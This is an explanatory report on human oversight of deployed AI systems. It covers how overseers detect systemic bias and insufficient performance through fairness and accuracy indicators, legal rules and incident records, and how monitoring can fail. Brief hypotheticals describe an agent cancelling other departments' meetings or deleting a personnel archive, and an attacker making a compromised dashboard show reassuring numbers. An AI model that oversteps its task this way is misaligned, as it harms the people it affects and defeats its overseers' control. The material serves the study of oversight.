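# Bias and insufficient performance in AI systems under human oversight: how the two failures are detected and monitored in operation

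## Human oversight and the measures of performance and fairness

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Overseers include recruiters who check how software scored an applicant, radiologists who correct a machine-written report, and technicians who follow a month of outputs on a dashboard. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

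Overseers look mostly for two failures, systemic bias and insufficient performance. Systemic bias occurs when the system repeatedly disadvantages a group, and it becomes visible only across many cases. Insufficient performance is error, miscalibration or instability too great for the system's intended use. Detecting either failure requires indicators, which are numbers drawn regularly from the running system and compared with a limit. Someone has to compute them and know what a good or bad value would mean.

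### What counts as oversight

Researchers in artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, from 29 June to 4 July 2025 to work out what human oversight is and when it succeeds. The meeting's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently.

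The full framework followed in March 2026 in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate a need. Because oversight is deliberate, a user who merely happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer. An organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Several people, ranks or organisations may share the work.

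On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person who reads every output but changes nothing is not overseeing the system effectively. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of oversight. The first is handover, in which a human takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, in which the human must recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which people override bad outputs and leave good ones alone so reliably that the human and machine together outperform either one alone.

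Other authors define oversight more narrowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what effects it has. An overseer might also have the job of monitoring system performance, but the paper does not count that job as part of oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), draws on that paper and concentrates on real-time supervision, because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect.

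Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2026 framework, so the wider definition is at least partly a revision by the same people. It is also the better definition for systemic bias and insufficient performance, because if oversight excludes monitoring the system's overall performance, it also excludes much of the work of finding these two failures.

The Dagstuhl report repeats the 2024 paper's account of an effective overseer. This person has causal power (an available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know enough about the risk and the action), self-control (they can decide on the action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the risk). Indicators support epistemic access by helping the overseer tell when to intervene, without which a control such as a stop button is of little use.

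### Three layers and one loop

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to an AI that scores recorded job interviews. Applicants film themselves answering questions. One module transcribes the answers, and an evaluation module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. The scoring is fully automatic. A hiring manager then uses the scores to choose whom to invite to an in-person interview, but may ignore them. Poor audio is known to make the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower the score.

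This system has three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks each output and, where needed, overrides it before it takes effect. Here the hiring manager does this for each applicant. A tool warns the manager of poor audio and of a high word error rate, which is roughly the share of words that the transcription gets wrong. If the score looks unreliable, the manager sets it aside and assesses the applicant independently.

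Aggregate oversight, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, means watching many outputs together over days or months. In their example, a technician monitors a dashboard of benchmarks, including shifts in the suitability ratings of different subgroups, and can warn the other overseers or stop the evaluation module. In other settings, overseers at this level may recalibrate, retrain or redesign a system, or change the task and the organisation around it.

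Compliance oversight means checking that the system and its other overseers meet the law, contracts and internal rules. Here compliance officers judge whether the problems colleagues report are fairness issues. They too can stop the module, and they suggest remedies.

Overseers in every layer monitor the work, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene. An intervention changes the work, so this loop starts again with monitoring. The loops also connect, because one overseer can report a problem to another. Suppose the hiring manager notices garbled transcripts from several applicants with similar accents. She judges their scores unreliable, decides to assess these applicants herself, and reports the pattern to the technician. The technician compares ratings across the whole applicant pool, finds a gap, and stops the module while a compliance officer examines the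 case.

Oversight can fail at several points. The relevant information may be missing, or the overseer may overlook or misread it. An overseer who understands the information may lack the authority or skill to act, or the available action may require too many resources. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues point to the large number of applicants and the short time available to check each one. Writing down the roles also revealed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

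The technician's dashboard in the example highlights benchmarks that are out of bounds and covers "different fairness metrics". Gaube and colleagues do not specify the metrics or the bounds, and they leave the decision to the overseers' training and discretion. An organisation that wants to run such a dashboard has to choose its own metrics and bounds.

### Measures of performance

The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the choice. A system of the kind just described scores 1,000 job applicants, of whom 700 are native English speakers and 300 are not. It passes those whose score reaches a cut-off and rejects the others. In both groups, 40% of the applicants are truly suitable for the job.

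| Invented example | Native speakers | Other applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable and passed (true positives) | 238 | 78 | 316 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Unsuitable but passed (false positives) | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives) | 378 | 162 | 540 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 80% | 85.6% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 32% | 37.6% |
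| True positive rate | 85% | 65% | 79% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Suitable share of those passed | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| Suitable share of those rejected | 10% | 21% | 13% |

The four counts at the top of the table make up a confusion matrix, which compares what the system decided with what was true. The other measures are all fractions calculated from these counts.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which here is 856 out of 1,000 (316 correct passes and 540 correct rejections). It is the figure people ask for first, but it has a serious weakness because it depends on how common suitable applicants are. A system that rejected everyone would be 60% accurate here, and 95% accurate if only 5% of applicants were suitable.

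The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, avoids this because it is calculated only from suitable applicants. It is the share of them that the system passes, 316 of 400, or 79%. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants that the system passes, 60 of 600, or 10%. Lowering the cut-off can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, and raising it has the opposite effect, so a vendor who quotes only one rate tells the buyer very little.

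Calibration is a property of the score, not of the decision to pass or reject. If the fit score is read as a probability, it is well calibrated when about 70% of applicants with a score near 70 turn out to be suitable, about 30% of those with a score near 30, and so on. A hiring manager who weighs the score against other evidence relies on this property. But a well-calibrated system is not necessarily useful. A system that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 40 would be perfectly calibrated in this batch, where 40% are suitable, but its scores would not distinguish any applicant from another.

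### Measures of fairness between groups

A fairness indicator usually takes one of these quantities, computes it separately for each group, and compares the results. Three comparisons are basic.

**Equal selection rates** means that the system should pass the same share of each group. In the example it passes 280 of 700 native speakers (40%) and 96 of the 300 other applicants (32%), a ratio of 0.80. The best-known limit for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies set out in guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally will not if it is greater than four-fifths.

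The invented system's ratio of exactly 0.80 just meets the rule, though strictly the text covers only ratios below or above four-fifths. First language is also not one of the listed categories, so an employer who used the limit here would be applying it beyond its stated scope. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Dashboards easily omit this qualification. In the example, if the system passed both groups at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this wide in only about 17 of every 1,000 such batches. An overseer who ran the significance test would therefore have reason to look further, even though the ratio passes.

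Under another provision, the agencies ordinarily do not expect an employer to examine the separate steps of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact overall. This enforcement policy is a poor guide for monitoring, because a later in-person interview can offset a skewed score without correcting it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends tracking fairness indicators by demographic group and decision stage, with a set procedure for escalating any disparity that exceeds its threshold.

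The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June, that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects regardless of intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. From 31 July the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts, with effect from January 2027. The agenda leaves the statute on disparate impact in place. Raghavan and Kim note in the *Georgetown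 Law Technology Review* that computer scientists also refer to the ratio as a measure of legal compliance in many of their efforts to make models fair.

Whatever courts rule about the ratio, it is a flawed indicator because it ignores which applicants are suitable. The employer in the example could pass 24 more unsuitable applicants from the smaller group, chosen at random, and bring both selection rates to 40%. The ratio would then be a perfect 1.00, but the 42 suitable people whom the system wrongly rejected in that group would still be rejected. Even in the original figures, the system meets the four-fifths rule only because it wrongly passed 60 unsuitable applicants. Without them, the selection rates would be 34% and 26%, and the ratio would drop to 0.76.

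**Equal error rates** require the system to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. In the example, the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 85% for native speakers and 65% for the other group. A suitable native speaker therefore has a 15% chance of rejection, while a suitable applicant from the other group has a 35% chance, more than twice as high. Comparing true positive rates directly exposes this failure.

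**Equal calibration.** A given score should indicate the same likelihood that an applicant is suitable, whichever group they belong to. When the only results are pass and reject, a rough equivalent is to compare the share of suitable applicants in each group for each result. Among those who passed, the shares are close, at 85% for native speakers and 81% for non-native speakers. Among those rejected, they are 10% and 21%, so a rejection is about twice as likely to be a mistake when the applicant is not a native speaker.

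In general a system cannot satisfy all three comparisons at once. Write *b* for the share of a group that is suitable, *TPR* for its true positive rate and *FPR* for its false positive rate. Then:

selection rate = *b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*

suitable share of those passed = *b* × *TPR* ÷ selection rate

Suppose that the system had a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but that only 20% of the second group were suitable, against 40% of the first. The selection rates would be 40% for the first group and 25% for the second, a ratio of 0.63, which breaches the four-fifths rule. The suitable share of those passed would be 85% in the first group and 68% in the second. Both differences arise because the error rates are equal while the shares of suitable applicants are not. An organisation whose groups differ in this way has to decide which kind of equality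 matters for its task, and that decision depends on values as much as on statistics. In the main example, both groups have the same share of suitable applicants, so a better system could meet all three standards together.

A system can treat groups equally and still perform poorly. A lottery that passed 40% of applicants at random would, on average, have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, but if 40% of applicants were qualified, it would be right only 52% of the time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI tools for screening résumés, warns of outputs that appear unbiased but lack the grounding needed for reliable hiring. It recommends that organisations demand evidence of both fairness and competence before they deploy such a tool.

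### Where the failure becomes visible

No single output in the example reveals the bias. A hiring manager who opens one rejected application sees a low score and perhaps a poor transcript. She may conclude that the score is wrong and override it, which helps that applicant, though experiments are needed to show how often people manage this. But she will also find wrongly rejected native speakers. If she caught every wrong rejection in the batch, she would have 84 files, 42 from each group, and the errors would look balanced. The disparity appears only when someone calculates the error rates, which are 15% (42 of 280) for one group and 35% (42 of 120) for the other.

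The difference is even harder to notice when applications arrive gradually. At 50 applicants a week, the batch takes 20 weeks to arrive, and an average week brings six suitable applicants from the smaller group. The system passes about four of them, but would pass about five at the native speakers' rate. A difference of about one person a week is small enough that anyone would attribute it to chance.

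Overall accuracy also hides the failure, because the errors of a smaller group count for less in the total. The figure of 85.6% is the average of 88% and 80%, weighted by group size. If the second group made up 5% of applicants instead of 30%, overall accuracy would be 87.6%, although the system would treat that group just as badly. Even separate accuracy figures for each group understate the problem. They differ by 8 points, while the true positive rates differ by 20, because most applicants are unsuitable and the system rejects unsuitable applicants equally well in both groups.

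Detecting this failure therefore requires aggregate oversight, with a dashboard that breaks down the right measure by the right groups. An employer that does not record first language cannot break the measure down by it.

### Ground truth

The table is unrealistic in one respect, because every figure except the totals and the selection rates depends on knowing who was suitable. That knowledge is a form of ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which an output is judged. Ground truth for a scan may be a biopsy result, while for a job applicant it is performance in the job, which nobody can observe until months after hiring and which is itself a matter of a supervisor's opinion.

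Ground truth never becomes available for rejected applicants. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself prevents some outcomes from being observed. Suppose that the employer in the example hires all 376 people whom the system passed and later finds out exactly how good they are. It learns that 85% of the native speakers and 81% of the others were suitable, a gap that looks harmless. But it cannot compute the true positive rate for either group, because its records do not show that 84 of the people it rejected were suitable. Selection rates, by contrast, need no ground truth and are available on the day of the decision, which helps to explain their appeal as an indicator despite their flaws.

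An employer can recover some of the missing information by having trained interviewers assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the score. This costs money, and it replaces the real outcome with a human judgment that may itself be biased.

### Drift

Measurements also become outdated through drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Drift can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. Gaube and colleagues assign drift monitoring to the aggregate layer, where a designer may eventually retrain the system. Different kinds of drift affect the indicators differently.

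Input drift is a change in the cases that reach the system. If the share of non-native speakers among the applicants rose from 30% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall from 85.6% to 83.2% and the overall true positive rate from 79% to 73%, even though the system would treat each group exactly as before. Both measures would fall because the system already performed worse for non-native speakers.

Outcome drift is a change in how common each true outcome is. Suppose a careless advertising campaign halved the share of suitable applicants in both groups, from 40% to 20%, while the error rates stayed the same. Accuracy would rise from 85.6% to 87.8%, because the system is better at rejecting unsuitable applicants than at passing suitable ones, and more applicants would now be unsuitable. But the share of passed applicants who were suitable would fall from 84% to 66%. A technician who monitored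 only accuracy would report an improvement, even though hiring managers would be interviewing about twice as many unsuitable candidates per 100 invitations.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, if job applicants started reading out answers written by a chatbot, a fluent, well-organised answer would no longer be a sign of a suitable candidate. The recordings could still sound much the same and the scores could keep their usual spread, so comparing this month's inputs with last year's might reveal nothing. To find the fault, the employer would need fresh ground truth, which would not be available until the new recruits had been in their jobs for some months.

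## Why bias and insufficient performance were singled out: frameworks, legal texts and incident records

An organisation that pays for indicators of accuracy and fairness could instead spend the money on detecting intruders, leaks of personal data or abuse by its own staff. Research on human oversight, the EU's AI Act and public records of AI incidents all give reasons to monitor bias and poor performance first. The incident records are the weakest of the three, although they look like the most solid evidence.

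### Errors of accuracy and errors of fairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, start from two risks. A system's outputs may be inaccurate, for instance when it misclassifies a case, or ethically objectionable, for instance because they are unfair. They call both "errors" and argue that oversight works only if people detect errors reliably. They analyse this task with a psychological model of how people detect signals. The model is straightforward to apply to inaccuracy, but applying it to unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

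Much depends on that choice, as an example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) shows. The provider of a hiring tool adopts the four-fifths limit for selection rates. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The rates are 0.40 and 0.30, a ratio of 75%, which is below the 80% limit and so breaches the provider's own standard. The overseer may still judge the selection fair. The arithmetic supports that judgement, because with seven places and two groups of ten, no split is more even than four to three, so the tool would breach the standard whomever it chose.

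*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three reasons in the literature to expect fairer decisions from human oversight. People may correct a system's biases and errors. They can be held liable, whereas a system without legal personality cannot. They can also respond with empathy, like a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. Only the first reason concerns defects in the system's outputs, and it groups bias with error. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, also groups them in its list of what people expect from a human in the loop. It gives "detecting and correcting bias and error" as its example of the first role, improving accuracy. The other roles include justifying decisions, taking legal liability, slowing a system down in useful ways and preserving jobs.

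Bias and error are probably prominent partly because organisations can count them, whereas they have no monthly figures for empathy.

The broader framework of Gaube and colleagues covers adversarial attacks, power cuts, and outputs that degrade people or violate their privacy, as well as bias and insufficient performance. Their worked examples suggest that which failures matter also depends on the task. They record unfair discrimination as the risk in hiring, but accidents and delays as the main risks in air traffic control, where they do not mention fairness between groups. Performance matters wherever an organisation relies on a system, while bias matters chiefly where the system sorts people, as in hiring, medicine, welfare and policing. This is a sound reason to monitor both in those fields.

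### Bias, accuracy and anomalies in the AI Act

The AI Act addresses the two failures in separate articles. For high-risk systems, Article 10 covers bias in data, Article 14 covers human oversight and Article 15 covers accuracy.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The article emphasises cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Policing software is the usual example. It sends patrols to a district, and the arrests they make there become new data about the district. Providers must also formulate their assumptions about what the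 data measure and represent, which matters a great deal in the health-cost case below. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the article's fifth paragraph and added references to Article 4a, but the duty to look for bias remains.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

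*Article 14* requires that a system enable its overseers to monitor its operation and to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which plainly covers insufficient performance. The article covers systemic bias less clearly. It never mentions discrimination, and it uses the word "bias" only in "automation bias", an overseer's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU. Corrêa and colleagues therefore conclude that oversight under the Act must also target bias. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise read Article 14 as covering much more than errors of accuracy. Both readings are persuasive, but they are inferences. Corrêa and colleagues also found that the Act mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and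 never defines it in a binding provision.

This difference in wording matters in practice because an overseer can compare the running system's accuracy with the level its provider declared, but the Act sets no comparable limit for fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A provider may set its own limit, as the hiring tool's provider did, but in their view the overseer need not follow it and should consider EU non-discrimination law, where courts have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that a system complies with that law just because every fairness indicator on a dashboard is within bounds.

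The Act does connect bias and insufficient performance in one place. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the technical documentation must include degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups. If the provider documents these properly, overseers have a baseline for at least one form of bias, unequal accuracy.

### What incident databases count

Records of past incidents should show whether bias and poor performance were the most frequent causes of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker as of 10 June 2026. Each incident falls into one of seven risk domains and has a confidence rating and 30 severity scores. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

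| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

System failures and discrimination together account for 557 incidents, or 37%, slightly fewer than malicious actors alone. This share overstates how often the two failures occur among the incidents, because both domains are broader than the failures themselves. The discrimination domain includes toxic content, which is a different problem from a repeated disadvantage in selection, and the system-failure domain includes incidents that affected warehouse workers and an aeroplane's passengers and crew. Placing each incident in a single domain also hides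 overlap. If poor transcripts lowered the scores of applicants with an accent, a coder would have to file the case under either failure or discrimination, although it is both.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a cross-regulatory study, seems at first to give the pairing much better support, because the top tier of its priority scheme contains only two categories, safety failures and discrimination. The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. Restricting the period to 2020–2026 and screening for relevance left 1,123. Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation removed about half of those, and two more rounds of manual review left 480. An automated analysis then searched the reports and their metadata for signs that the organisations had met their duties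 under three governance frameworks. It counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for example, as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. The researchers based their priority scheme on the results.

That ranking cannot show that these two harms are the most common, because the study had already excluded the main competing categories. In the MIT figures, excluding malicious actors and misinformation raises the share of system failures and discrimination from 37% to 76%. The tiers are also based on how often the reports lacked evidence of compliance, which ranged from 60% to 87% across risk categories, rather than on how often each harm occurred. If a keyword search finds no mention of monitoring, the organisation may have done none, or the journalist may not have written about it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and leave a comparison with expert coding to future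 research. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' disclosures, is more transparent because it links each label to the passage that supports it, so readers can dispute the coding case by case.

Mumtaz and colleagues' most useful result for oversight is that internal monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings exposed the other 456. The true internal share is probably higher, since an organisation that finds and fixes a fault quietly has no reason to publish it.

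Reporting bias distorts the recorded mix of harms as well as the total. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five successive filters between an incident and a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and leave a record that survives. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. If 80% of one kind of incident passes each filter and 50% of another does, 33% of the first kind and 3% of the second reach the database. Two equally common harms would then differ about tenfold in the published count.

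Dramatic harm to a well-resourced, English-speaking individual passes these filters more easily than diffuse harm does. In the framework's example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Such harm is systemic bias almost by definition. Gradual miscalibration probably goes unrecorded too. The 16% for discrimination and toxicity could therefore be far below the real share, but nobody can calculate the gap from the database alone.

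Growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports 149 documented incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and treats these figures as severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. More use, more press attention or worse systems could each produce such a rise. The totals also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which a system could have gone wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, takes care to define prevalence as frequency among public reports, not among children's interactions with AI.

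Incident records show that bias and insufficient performance both occur and become public, often through outsiders. However, the records give no basis for ranking these failures above other harms.

### When an accurate system is unfair

In the invented hiring example, bias was a performance problem that fell mostly on one group, and better transcription would probably have reduced both the overall error and the gap between groups. Many cases of bias have this form. But a system that predicts the wrong thing can put one group at a disadvantage even if it is accurate by every measure its overseers use, so bias is not always a special case of poor performance.

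The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using scores and health records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th led to a referral to the patient's own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

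The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost. Sicker people generally need more treatment, which makes cost a plausible substitute for need, but in this hospital's data the relation between cost and illness differed by race. Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Unequal access to care had lowered spending on Black patients relative to their illness, so the algorithm rated them as lower risk than equally sick White patients.

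To test for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score's calibration in the two groups. With *R* for the risk score, *Y* for an outcome and *E* for an average, the condition is:

*E*[*Y* | *R*, Black] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, White]

The algorithm came close to meeting the condition when *Y* was cost, but failed badly when *Y* was health. At the same score, the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The two results are compatible because if two patients cost the same and the health system spends less per condition on one of them, that patient must be sicker. Had costs at that score been exactly equal, these figures would imply that the system spent about 21% less per condition on Black patients.

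The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An overseer with a conventional dashboard would have had little chance of noticing the problem, because predicted cost matched actual cost reasonably well in both groups. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the system appeared to favour them. Only a separate measure of health revealed the bias. Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what data measure, which would cover the assumption here that cost reflects health, but this helps only if someone also tests the assumption.

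A skewed ground truth can cause the same problem even when the target sounds right. If the invented hiring system predicted supervisors' ratings perfectly, it would repeat any mistakes in those ratings. Say the supervisors recognise all 280 suitable native speakers but only 90 of the 120 suitable people in the other group. Measured against the ratings, the system is 100% accurate and its error rates are equal, but it rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants in the smaller group. The selection rates, 40% and 30%, would reveal the problem here because the two groups are equally suitable. In the hospital, the groups were not equally ill, and selection rates pointed in the wrong direction.

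In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data bias: too few examples of a group, skewed labels and stand-in variables. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. More data on Black patients would have helped the hospital's algorithm predict their costs more accurately, but the algorithm would still have underestimated their needs.

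A comparison of outcomes can also miss bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out in the totals. Selection rates are then equal, but individuals still face different rules depending on their group. An overseer can discover this only with access to both the scores and the reasons behind them.

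### Risks that fit neither failure

The first objection to concentrating on these two failures is that it can overlook misuse, the largest domain in the MIT data. When a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program to imitate someone's daughter, the program is performing well, and better performance makes it more dangerous. If it also works equally well for every accent, as it may, it will score well on indicators of both accuracy and fairness. Yet Article 14 expressly extends oversight to reasonably foreseeable misuse, so an organisation that monitors only bias and poor performance may fall short of the article's aim.

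Privacy also fits poorly under bias or insufficient performance. A recruitment tool might become more accurate, and fairer between groups, by reading applicants' private messages. The people affected would have a serious complaint, but neither indicator could detect it.

Security attacks differ from other failures because someone plans them. An attacker who has found an input that reliably deceives a system may use it only once, on the case that matters, and leave the monthly averages unchanged. Gaube and colleagues add that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves. For example, a compromised dashboard could continue to show reassuring numbers during an attack.

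Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, raise a more basic difficulty because they may act before anyone receives an output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the standard oversight arrangements, in which a person approves each decision, steps in for exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall results. Their designers all had in mind a classifier, which sorts cases and hands its output to a human. If the employer in the hiring example replaced its scoring software with an agent and told it to fill the interview calendar, the agent might score every applicant correctly and then cancel other departments' meetings to free up rooms. Error rates for applicants, in total or by group, would not include the cancelled meetings. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many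 interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment.

### How far the word "performance" can stretch

Defenders of the pairing can reply that these objections define performance too narrowly. If performance means doing what the organisation intended under the conditions the system meets in operation, then an agent that cancels meetings and a classifier that an attacker deceives have both performed badly. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, since "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" could describe either event.

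Technical usage also supports this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that someone has altered to mislead a model, from natural robustness, which concerns ordinary changes in the data. For example, a hospital's new X-ray machine may change the format of its images enough to cause errors in a model trained on the old ones. Whether the change is deliberate or ordinary, a model that passed its tests gives wrong answers on inputs unlike those in the tests, so it seems arbitrary to call only the ordinary case a performance failure.

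The reply works for some attacks and many mistakes by agents, but not for misuse or most invasions of privacy, where the system does exactly what its user or owner wants. If "performance" covered those too, it would just mean "absence of harm", and overseers would learn nothing from being told to monitor it.

Even where the wider meaning of "insufficient performance" works, it is less precise. A true positive rate has a numerator, a denominator and a rule for deciding which cases belong in each, so anyone with the same records can check it. Attacks have no comparable denominator, because attackers choose inputs that the system handles badly. The error rate on last month's ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to the next attack. Agents may have a success rate, but it can be useless. An agent that completes 99,999 actions correctly and then deletes a personnel archive has a success rate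 of 99.999%, because the rate counts every error equally, however serious it is.

A broad indicator also makes it harder to choose a response. Drift may require retraining, an intrusion may require disconnecting the system and preserving the logs, and an overreaching agent may need fewer permissions. With a single warning labelled "performance", the overseer would have to work out which of these had happened, possibly while the damage continued.

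It is better to keep the narrow meanings of the two terms and make only a modest case for pairing them. Bias and insufficient performance are the failures that an organisation can find by counting many similar decisions about people, which makes them suitable for indicators wherever they rank among the harms of AI. Misuse, privacy, attacks and agents' actions need separate controls. Article 15 makes a similar distinction. It calls for benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and requires providers to declare their accuracy figures. For cybersecurity, it requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, but does not require a figure.

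## Statistical theory: detecting a fall in performance when the true outcomes are late or missing

An organisation that counts errors must distinguish a real fall in performance from chance variation. The invented hiring system makes errors on 14.4% of applicants, so its overseer should expect about seven errors in a week with 50 applicants, but four or eleven would be unremarkable. Statisticians developed methods for handling this variation in factories, and hospitals later adopted them. The methods work well when someone learns soon after each output whether it was right. In hiring, medicine and welfare, people often learn this months later or never, and monitoring then depends on assumptions that data from the running system cannot confirm.

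### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that hospitals monitor AI systems with control charts, a standard quality-assurance tool. A control chart plots a measure such as the error rate over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Variation inside the limits is probably common-cause variation, the unavoidable scatter of a stable process. A value outside them suggests special-cause variation, which results from a change such as new treatment guidelines at the hospital. Someone should then look for the cause.

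Suppose that trained interviewers can establish within days whether each applicant to the hiring system was suitable, and that 200 people apply every four weeks. A common rule sets the limit three standard errors above the normal error rate. The standard error is √(0.144 × 0.856 ÷ 200), or 2.5 percentage points, so the limit is 21.8%. If the true error rate rose to 20%, the observed rate would cross this limit in only about one four-week period in four, and the overseer would detect the rise after about 750 applicants on average. This rule is slow because it treats each period separately. Rates of 19%, 20% and 21% in successive periods would all stay under the limit, although together they are strong evidence of a change.

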